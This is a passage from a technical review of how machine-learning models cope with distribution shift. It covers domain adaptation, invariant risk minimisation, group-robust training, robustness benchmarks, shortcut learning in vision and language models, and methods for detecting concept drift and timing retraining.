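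They then trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images. In all four tests, accuracy in the new domain rose within the first 10 iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy in the training domain kept rising. A developer without deployment labels would not know when to stop training. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a consistent measurement, in which the best joint error was much higher on domain-adversarial features than on those of an ordinary pre-trained network.

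Zhao and colleagues also proposed a bound without λ*. Its last term is the average difference between the true relations in the two domains, which is zero under covariate shift. The bound therefore seems to make covariate shift and a small distance sufficient, which would contradict the impossibility theorem. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) resolves the conflict for bounds of this kind by requiring the model class to contain the true relations. In the example with odd and even steps, thresholds can't express a relation that alternates at every step. A class that could express it could also tell the two domains apart, so d would no longer be small.

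### Relations that hold in every domain

Domain-adversarial training matches how often each feature occurs, but not how the features relate to the answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in several labelled training domains, and needs no deployment inputs. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on cows at the beach. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. Developers usually shuffle all the photos together, which destroys the information needed to notice this.

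Let Φ be the function that computes the features, w a classifier that uses them, and R_e the risk in domain e. Invariant risk minimisation solves

minimise Σₑ R_e(w∘Φ), such that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every domain e

This is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a number fixed at 1 and measures the slope of each domain's loss with respect to that number. If the slope is not zero in some domain, rescaling the output would lower the loss there, so the model is not yet the best one for that domain. Training minimises the total loss plus a multiple of the squared slopes.

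Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is below 5. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Then they coloured every image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only grey images.

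The reason is easy to see in the two-bit version of the task in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), where the only inputs are shape and colour. To be best, a classifier that uses colour would have to assign its preferred label a probability of 80% in one domain and 90% in the other, so no single classifier of this kind is best in both. A classifier that uses shape would assign 75% in both, so the same one can be best in each.

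Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method fails. In their setup, some features have a fixed relation to the answer, while the relation of others varies by domain. If the inputs are a linear function of these features, the method finds the right solution only when there are more training domains than varying features. Each domain rules out one way of combining the varying features, so with too few domains some combination still looks stable. A model that uses this combination satisfies the method's condition and has a lower training loss than the model the method is meant to find. The coloured digits are an easy case because they have two training domains and only one varying feature, but photographs from different hospitals or cities vary in far more ways.

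The problem is worse in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training data and all the features everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because it behaves correctly on almost the entire training distribution, and the number of examples needed to tell it apart from the right model grows exponentially with the number of varying features. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it makes the same predictions as a model trained in the ordinary way, and it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs if the varying features reverse their relation to the answer. The construction proves that such models exist and that the objective can favour them, but it doesn't show how often training finds them.

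### Preparing for the worst case

Another approach is to list the possible shifts in advance. In distributionally robust optimisation, the developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that might occur in deployment and looks for the model that does best under the worst of them:

minimise over f: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

The guarantee covers only the shifts in the set. Suppose 𝒬 contains every mix of dark and light roads, with P(y|x) unchanged. The original road model is wrong on 40% of dark roads and 2% of light ones, so the developer knows, without seeing any deployment inputs, that its error can't exceed 40% however the mix changes. But the guarantee fails if ice makes 80% of dark roads slippery, as in the concept-shift example. The developer could cover ice as well by including every mix of the four combinations of surface and slipperiness, but then no rule based on the surface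 alone can guarantee an error below 50%, which is the error rate of a coin toss.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the general problem with broad sets, which lead to models trained for implausible cases. In the paper's group version, the developer divides the training data into groups based on a suspected spurious feature, and 𝒬 contains every mix of those groups. The worst mix always consists of a single group, so training minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

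One of their tests uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Group training with standard settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, but it made almost no difference on two other data sets. As with Byrd and Lipton's class weights, a network that fits every training image has no errors left for the method to act on. Stopping group training early solved this problem and raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. Stopping ordinary training early reduced worst-group accuracy to 6.7%, because the network had learned the common groups first.

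Group training requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label it in every training example. Arjovsky and colleagues note that minimising the worst error over the training domains amounts to ordinary training with some weighting of those domains. This approach protects against new mixtures of familiar conditions, but not against conditions outside them.

### Why the cause of a shift matters

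A rise in images of dark roads can fit either covariate shift or label shift, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If rain has made more roads slippery, the developer should raise the predicted probability of "slippery". If a city has laid new asphalt that is dark but grips well, the model needs labelled examples of it. If dirt on the lens is darkening the images, the lens needs cleaning.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows the same ambiguity with coloured digits. Its experiments link colour to the label in three ways: the label influences the colour, a hidden factor influences both, or the selection of images favours certain combinations. P(y|x) differs between domains only in the first two cases.

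*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that developers should start with how the data were produced. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis well at one hospital and poorly at another. Because the inputs differ between the two, investigators try importance weighting, but this helps little. The model does poorly because the hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

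In their framework, developers draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and indicate which variables depend on the site. One of their examples is a model that recognises melanoma from photographs of skin. Some doctors draw markings around suspicious spots, so a model can learn to associate the markings with cancer. In the graph, the disease affects the skin's appearance in the same way everywhere, while the markings depend on each clinic's habits. Developers could therefore edit the markings out of the training images, or train on images from several clinics with different habits.

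The main advantage of this approach is that developers can use it before a shift happens. Someone who knows that clinics mark skin differently can address the problem without data from the new clinic. Causal assumptions are also easier to judge than λ*, because nobody has an intuition for the best joint error of a class of neural networks. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues had asked for assumptions that an expert in the field could assess, and hospital staff can find out whether two wards use the same monitors.

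But a wrong graph leads to the wrong remedy, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. They also point out that some shifts come from changes in clinical protocols, budgets or professional norms, which may be impossible to express in a graph. With images, the inputs are only pixels, so a method has to learn the relevant causes from data and can fail in the ways that Rosenfeld and colleagues described. Restricting a model to stable features can also reduce its accuracy when conditions don't change. In the coloured-digits task, the best model that ignores colour is right 75% of the time, while a model using only colour would be right 85% of the time under the training conditions. If the expected shift is weak, an unstable feature may be worth keeping.

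## Do robust training methods or larger models do better under real shifts?

Most of the methods in the previous section did well on data that their inventors had built or chosen, such as the coloured digits. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested models on shifts that nobody had tailored to a particular method, and the specialised methods rarely beat ordinary training. More varied training data made a larger difference, but some failures remain, and average scores can hide them.

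### Distorted and re-collected test images

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for years researchers measured progress in computer vision by accuracy on its test images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by distorting those images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, at five levels of severity. For each distortion, they compared a network's total error over the five levels with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, from 2015, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), but on average only 23% fewer on distorted images. The reduction was 34% for fog, 22% for snow and 11% for one kind of blur. Distortion added about as many errors for ResNet-50 as for AlexNet.

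Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not cope with other types, so training on distorted images may not be a general remedy. They therefore discouraged developers from training on the distortions in their benchmark, since a good score would then be weak evidence that a model could handle new ones.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original steps as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period and paid online workers to check the labels. On the 10,000 new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could account for about one point of the drop. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and newer networks lost slightly less accuracy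 than older ones. If years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the old scores, the newest networks should have lost the most.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a reason, reported in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of workers who agreed with a label, but that share is noisy when each image gets few votes, so harder images got through. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. This makes the networks look better, but a difference in data collection that a careful team had missed was still enough to cancel about five years of progress.

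### Specialised methods against ordinary training

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections. The methods included ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation, domain-adversarial training and group training. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A method trains on all domains but one, then classifies images from the one left out. In their test suite, DomainBed, every method used the same network for a given collection and the same routine alterations of the training images, and was tuned over 20 random combinations of settings. After training 45,900 networks, they concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best specialised method.

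Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, with 85.7% against 84.5% on the one with paintings and cartoons. Part of that lead probably comes from using a larger network than most earlier work on this collection. Differences in network and tuning could also have favoured the specialised methods in earlier comparisons, since each new paper used its own.

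Some of DomainBed's shifts are artificial, while those in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten data sets, come from real uses. In one data set, a network learns to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and is then tested on slides from a hospital that stains and photographs them differently. A network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 93.2% of images from the familiar hospitals and 70.3% from the new one. Other data sets have satellite images from later years, wildlife photographs from new cameras, and online comments that mention different demographic groups. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which no specialised method consistently beat ordinary training on either benchmark.

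*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, with artificial shifts in clinical data, the specialised methods had a significant advantage only when a spurious feature predicted the answer extremely well in training and that relationship then reversed. Ordinary training did worse than chance in that case, but the specialised methods still performed far worse than a model trained on data without the spurious feature.

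### Choosing a model without deployment data

Every training method has settings, and developers normally pick the ones that score best on held-back data. Under a shift, this can lead them to choose the wrong model. On the coloured digits, for example, a developer who went by accuracy in the training domains would pick ordinary training over invariant risk minimisation, which does far better in the test domain.

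Holding out one training domain at a time to simulate a new one also selects the wrong classifier here. A classifier that uses only colour still beats one that uses only shape on the held-out domains, because colour matches the label in most images in both training domains. Labelled data from deployment would show which classifier works better there, but the method is supposed to work without such data.

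Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe choosing a method's settings as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and they call a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing them. Some earlier papers did not report how the researchers chose settings, so they may have used the test data.

Labels for the spurious feature help if they are accurate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways to correct models that had learned a spurious feature in images of follicles. When the validation data had true labels for that feature, the model with the best validation score also did best on the test data, though models with similar validation scores still differed noticeably there. When an automated tool supplied the labels, choosing a model by its validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

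### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the best model before a shift is often the best one after it. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy after it. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation on the re-collected ImageNet images and 98.4% on the satellite images from WILDS. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Accuracy still fell after the shifts, but improving a model on the old data reliably improved it on the new data too.

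Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple example. Inputs of two classes form round clouds of width σ around the centres μ and −μ, in a space with many dimensions. If a linear classifier has a direction θ of length 1, its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ. It also moves the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. Then

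Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + β θ·Δ/(γσ)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is nearly zero and every classifier lies on the same line. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5%, and an accuracy of 99% falls to 94.8%.

This derivation holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If Δ points against a feature they rely on, the last term is negative, and most negative for the models that rely on that feature most. This happens with the coloured digits, where the classifiers that use colour do best before the shift and worst after it.

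Miller and colleagues also found exceptions in less contrived data. Among networks with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The line also fitted poorly when they added plain random noise to small photographs, explaining only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, an improvement their theory predicts.

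D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called exceptions like the hospital one "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same test accuracy but differed much more on distorted ImageNet images and on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Several combinations of features fitted the training data equally well, and chance determined which one each network learned, a difference that testing on data from the training distribution cannot reveal.

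In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues found real data sets on which models with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. Many studies keep only the models with the highest accuracy before the shift, and Teney and colleagues point out that on such data sets this necessarily discards the models that are most accurate after it.

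### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line reveals a defect in the benchmarks, not that spurious features rarely do much harm. If a shift reverses a spurious feature, the models that exploit it best before the shift should suffer most. A benchmark in which accuracy before and after the shift rises together therefore contains no such reversal, and it cannot show whether a method has removed spurious features. Most of the data sets they checked have this problem. *Spawrious* (2023) had already noted that neither DomainBed, apart from its coloured digits, nor the satellite image data in WILDS has built-in spurious features that reverse.

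Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but learned to detect chest tubes instead, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The model could therefore miss patients who don't have a tube yet and still need the diagnosis. Testing it at a new hospital would not reveal the fault if the X-rays there also showed mostly treated patients.

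The argument shows that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing methods that remove spurious features, but not that harmful reversals are common. The shifts in WILDS come from real uses, so the absence of harmful reversals there could also mean that such reversals are rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched existing benchmarks for test examples on which models with higher accuracy before the shift did worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set, used some of them for the search, and checked the result on others. The table shows the largest subset of examples they found in which the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was −0.3 or lower.

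| Data set | Test examples after the shift | Largest subset with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, new demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects from a different photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
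| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all test examples and −0.60 in the subset. Models that were better overall tended to do worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficult or mislabelled images alone don't explain the negative correlation.

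A deliberate search found these subsets, so developers can't use their size to estimate how often such cases will dominate in deployment. But a hospital with many pleural patients could plausibly use an X-ray model, and developers who chose the model for it in the usual way could end up with a bad one. The subset of sketches was small, which suggests that the search doesn't find large reversals everywhere.

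Spurious features also undermine a promising way to estimate accuracy without labels. Baek and colleagues observed that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows the same line. A developer can then estimate accuracy by measuring agreement on unlabelled deployment inputs. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this method systematically overestimates accuracy when the data contain spurious correlations. The networks can agree because they have learned the same wrong feature.

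### What large pretrained models changed

A pretrained model has learned from a large general data set. Developers can use it directly or fine-tune it by training it further on examples of their own task. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than others both before and after a shift. On the satellite images they stayed on the same line as the other networks, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may show scenes from more varied viewpoints than the wildlife training photographs do, so networks pretrained on it may cope better with a new camera's angle. The satellite images were all taken from directly overhead, so experience with varied viewpoints would help less there.

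CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, made a larger difference. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. It has one network that turns images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text, and training makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with the names of the possible classes and picks the closest. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

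On the standard ImageNet test images, the best version of CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet network both scored 76.2%. On Recht and colleagues' images, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ordinary network 64.3%, and on sketches of the same objects they scored 60.2% and 25.2%. No specialised training method had produced a gain this large. The advantage was smaller on newly collected versions of another image dataset, where Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the usual line relating accuracy on the original and new images.

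CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text in classification, and the loss function. The variety of the images accounted for most of it, and the other four contributed little or nothing.

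Sketches lie outside the support of ImageNet's photographs, but probably not outside that of the several hundred million internet pictures used to train CLIP. CLIP may therefore do well on these tests more because the shifts are small for it than because it copes with shifts in general. The distinction hardly matters to a developer whose users send in sketches, but it matters a great deal if the deployment inputs are of a kind that rarely appears online, such as the output of a new sensor.

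Fine-tuning can remove part of the benefit. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet's test images but can make it less accurate on drawings or unusual photographs of the same objects. In 2021, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed an early remedy, which averages each parameter of the fine-tuned model with its value before fine-tuning. Other methods add a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the parameters, internal features or outputs close to those of the original model.

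Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, found that penalties of this kind work for some versions of CLIP and not for others. Their own method makes distorted copies x̃ of the training images x and minimises

ordinary loss + λ₁ · average of |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · average of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where f is the model in training, f₀ is the original model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first penalty keeps the model's answers on distorted images close to the original ones, and the second makes its answers on an image and its distorted copy agree. This improved accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift for all four versions of CLIP that they tried. But the distorted copies are only a stand-in for the real shift, so the developer is again guessing what the new conditions will look like.

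### Shortcuts in vision-language and language models

Current general-purpose models train on far more data than CLIP did, and many answer questions about images directly. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such models' mistakes to look for spurious features. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions from existing image tests wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4o which errors might come from a spurious feature, and human annotators accepted 194 of its suggestions. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present.

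This left 124 questions. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. In another, a person who is only walking with ski poles appears to be skiing. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Original 124 images | Generated images with the spurious feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
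| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The first column exaggerates the problem, especially for GPT-4o, because the researchers chose the images from GPT-4o's errors. The generated images are a fairer test of o3 and o4-mini, because the researchers didn't use those models to select the questions. Both were still more than 30 points less accurate on the generated images than on ordinary questions. These two models date from spring 2025 and were the newest OpenAI models in the study, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

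A prompt that warned GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the spurious features and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the others rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so what it learned applied beyond the features it was trained on. But overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the model needs some of these shortcuts for ordinary questions, such as using an umbrella as a sign of rain.

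Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of an open model, OLMo-2, on facts such as the country a city belongs to. Each kind of fact always came in its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was right 94% of the time when a fact came in its usual pattern and 40% when it came in another kind of fact's pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the old answer 93% of the time. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy from a change of pattern as the largest.

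This experiment shows that a language model can learn such a shortcut when the training data make it perfectly reliable. The evidence that models in use have learned it is weaker. On reworded prompts, GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts correctly 69% of the time with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so any model that is sensitive to wording, for whatever reason, would show some drop. They call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on the data in question. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

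### Fewer failures or rarer ones?

One reading of these results is that scale solves most of the problem. With enough varied training data, night scenes, sketches and new cameras are no longer shifts. CLIP's results support this, and so in a way does SpuriVerse, which narrowed almost 56,000 questions to 124, or about 0.2%. That figure is a lower bound, since GPT-4o made the first selection and could easily have overlooked some of its own shortcuts, but it suggests that the model doesn't fail whenever the background changes.

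On the other reading, scale moves the failures to combinations that are rare even in very large data sets, such as an umbrella in sunshine. The chest X-ray results fit this reading, because the models with the best average performance were worse for an identifiable group of patients. Both readings can be true, and which one matters more depends on how much harm an error does. Mistakes on 0.2% of images are acceptable in a photo-search service, but a car that processes many images every second will regularly encounter rare combinations, and its developers may have only a handful of examples from which to estimate how it will behave.

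## How does a model keep up with a world that keeps changing?

The methods described so far prepare a model for new conditions in advance or correct for a single change. Many deployed models face a distribution that keeps changing, so their developers have to keep updating them. For each update, developers have only a few recent examples that reflect current conditions and many older ones that may no longer apply.

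### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) classifies drift by its speed and by whether old conditions return. In sudden drift, the relation between input and answer changes at once, as when an overnight frost makes 80% of dark roads slippery instead of 40%. In gradual drift, cases that follow the new relation become more and more common among the old ones, as when a city replaces its asphalt street by street. In incremental drift, the relation passes through intermediate states, as when tyres slowly lose their grip, though many authors call this gradual drift too. In recurring drift, earlier conditions come back, as winter does every year.

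Old data are misleading after a sudden change and partly useful during a gradual one. Under recurring drift they become useful again.

### How much old data to keep

The simplest way to follow a moving quantity is to average its last W readings. Suppose each reading is the true value plus independent noise with variance σ². The average then has a noise variance of σ²/W, so a longer window reduces the noise. But if the true value moves by δ per step, the readings in the window are on average about W/2 steps old, and the average lags behind by δW/2. The expected squared error is

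σ²/W + δ²W²/4

Its derivative with respect to W is −σ²/W² + δ²W/2, which is zero when

W = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

For σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best window is about 27 readings.

| Window W | Noise variance | Squared lag | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 6.250 | 2.50 |

An average of 100 readings is worse here than an average of five. If the value moved ten times more slowly, the best window would be 126 readings. Developers rarely know δ, and it can change. After a sudden jump, a window of W readings contains some outdated ones for the next W steps. It is best to use a long window before the jump and discard the old readings right after it, but this requires knowing when the jump happened. Adaptive controllers, which adjust a machine's control settings as it runs, face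 the same trade-off over how much old data to keep.

### Detectors that watch the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, looks for a rise in a model's error rate. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, describe how it works. After i predictions, let p be the share that were wrong and s = √(p(1−p)/i) its standard error. If the distribution is stable, the error rate of a model that keeps learning should fall as it sees more examples. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and uses two thresholds:

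warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

Developers can start saving examples at the warning and train a new model on them if the drift signal follows.

Suppose the road model has made 1,000 predictions, 5.8% of them wrong, and p + s is at its lowest. The standard error is 0.74 percentage points, which puts the warning threshold at 7.3% and the drift threshold at 8.0%. Ice then raises the error rate on new roads to 9.8%. If errors come at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 240 more roads and the drift signal after about 650. With 10,000 earlier predictions instead of 1,000, the drift signal would come after about 1,340 roads, because p is an average over the whole history. Slow drift is even harder for DDM to detect, and a later version, EDDM, tracks the number of predictions between errors instead.

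ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a 2007 method for detecting drift, keeps a window of recent errors. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the average error in the two parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals drift and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The window is therefore long in stable periods and short after a change.

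The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray by chance, whatever the distribution. For a single comparison of two parts with n predictions each, and a false-alarm probability of at most 0.2%, the averages must differ by at least √(ln(1000)/n). Confirming a rise from 5.8% to 9.8% by this rule takes about 4,300 predictions in each part. ADWIN makes many comparisons, so it needs a stricter threshold.

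### Late and missing answers

Both detectors need the correct answer soon after each prediction. A car may detect within seconds that a road was slippery, but *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists cases where the answer takes much longer. A bank confirms fraud only after a dispute ends, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) adds the extreme case in which the answer never arrives.

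If the delay in labels doesn't depend on the model or the answer, the measured error rate is correct but out of date. How much this matters depends on how fast conditions change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the duration of the drift. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive before the new relation has replaced the old one, but at a ratio of 2, the relation that produced a label has disappeared by the time the label arrives. In experiments in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022), accuracy fell as the delay grew, and drift detectors did poorly when labels were both late and scarce.

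Selective feedback is worse than delayed feedback because it biases the estimated error rate. A lender sees repayments only from applicants it approved. If the kind of applicant it rejects becomes more reliable, the lender's measured error rate stays the same and neither detector signals a change.

Paying people to label everything is rarely an option. Sethi and Kantardzic estimated that labelling just 0.5% of the 500 million tweets posted each day would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 workers. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper method for the telecoms company Ericsson. Experts label at most about 1% of recent examples, picked from clusters of similar ones. A second model learns from these labels, and a detector such as DDM tracks how often that model disagrees with the deployed one. On an internal Ericsson data set, the method improved precision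 by 57.1% over an earlier method that also used partial labels, while using 99% fewer labels. Detectors that use no labels miss a pure concept shift, such as the ice in the road example.

### Is drift detection worth doing?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem even when labels arrive immediately. A detector splits a window of data into two samples and compares them, so the result depends on where the split falls. In their example, the mean of a quantity rises in small steps from 0 to 10. Splitting the window in the middle gives two samples whose means are only about 5 apart, and neither sample matches the distribution at the start or at the end. Moving the split towards one end makes one sample more accurate and the other less accurate.

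They also point out that researchers usually can't check whether a detection is correct, because real data do not come with a record of when the distribution changed. Even a detector that fires at random could improve accuracy, because every alarm leads to retraining on fresh data, yet researchers often take improved accuracy as proof that a detector works.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on 11 data streams. The table shows the percentage accuracy on six of the streams for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The adaptive forest uses drift detectors to replace trees that have become inaccurate. In this test, it receives new labels in the same batches as the forests that retrain periodically.

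| Stream | Trained once | Retrained on recent data | Retrained on all past data | Adaptive, with drift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 62.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Insects, sudden change | 55.8 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 66.7 |
| Insects, incremental change | 19.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| Keystrokes | 51.9 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Weather | 72.8 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 77.2 |
| Rialto | 14.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 63.3 |

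An ordinary forest retrained at intervals beat the adaptive forest on all 11 streams. Retraining on all past data worked best on eight streams, and retraining on recent data worked best on the other three. When the adaptive forest could update after every example, it did better and had the best median rank of all the methods in the study. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from frequent updates.

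The forests that never retrained did much worse on most streams, so the results do not show that drift is harmless. But those forests had learned from only about the first 100 examples, so part of the gap reflects a lack of data. For a developer who gets labels promptly and can retrain cheaply, the choice of model and regular retraining matter more than a detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for detection, but they want detectors to show where and how the data have changed, since a developer can learn little about what to do from an alarm alone.

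### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Retraining is often expensive, which makes its timing more important. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs: retraining at fixed intervals, retraining when the recent error rate passes a threshold, and retraining when the ADWIN algorithm detects drift. Each run allowed between 5 and 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. The table shows average accuracy after the drift on artificial data, for a simple linear model that did not change between retrainings.

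| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

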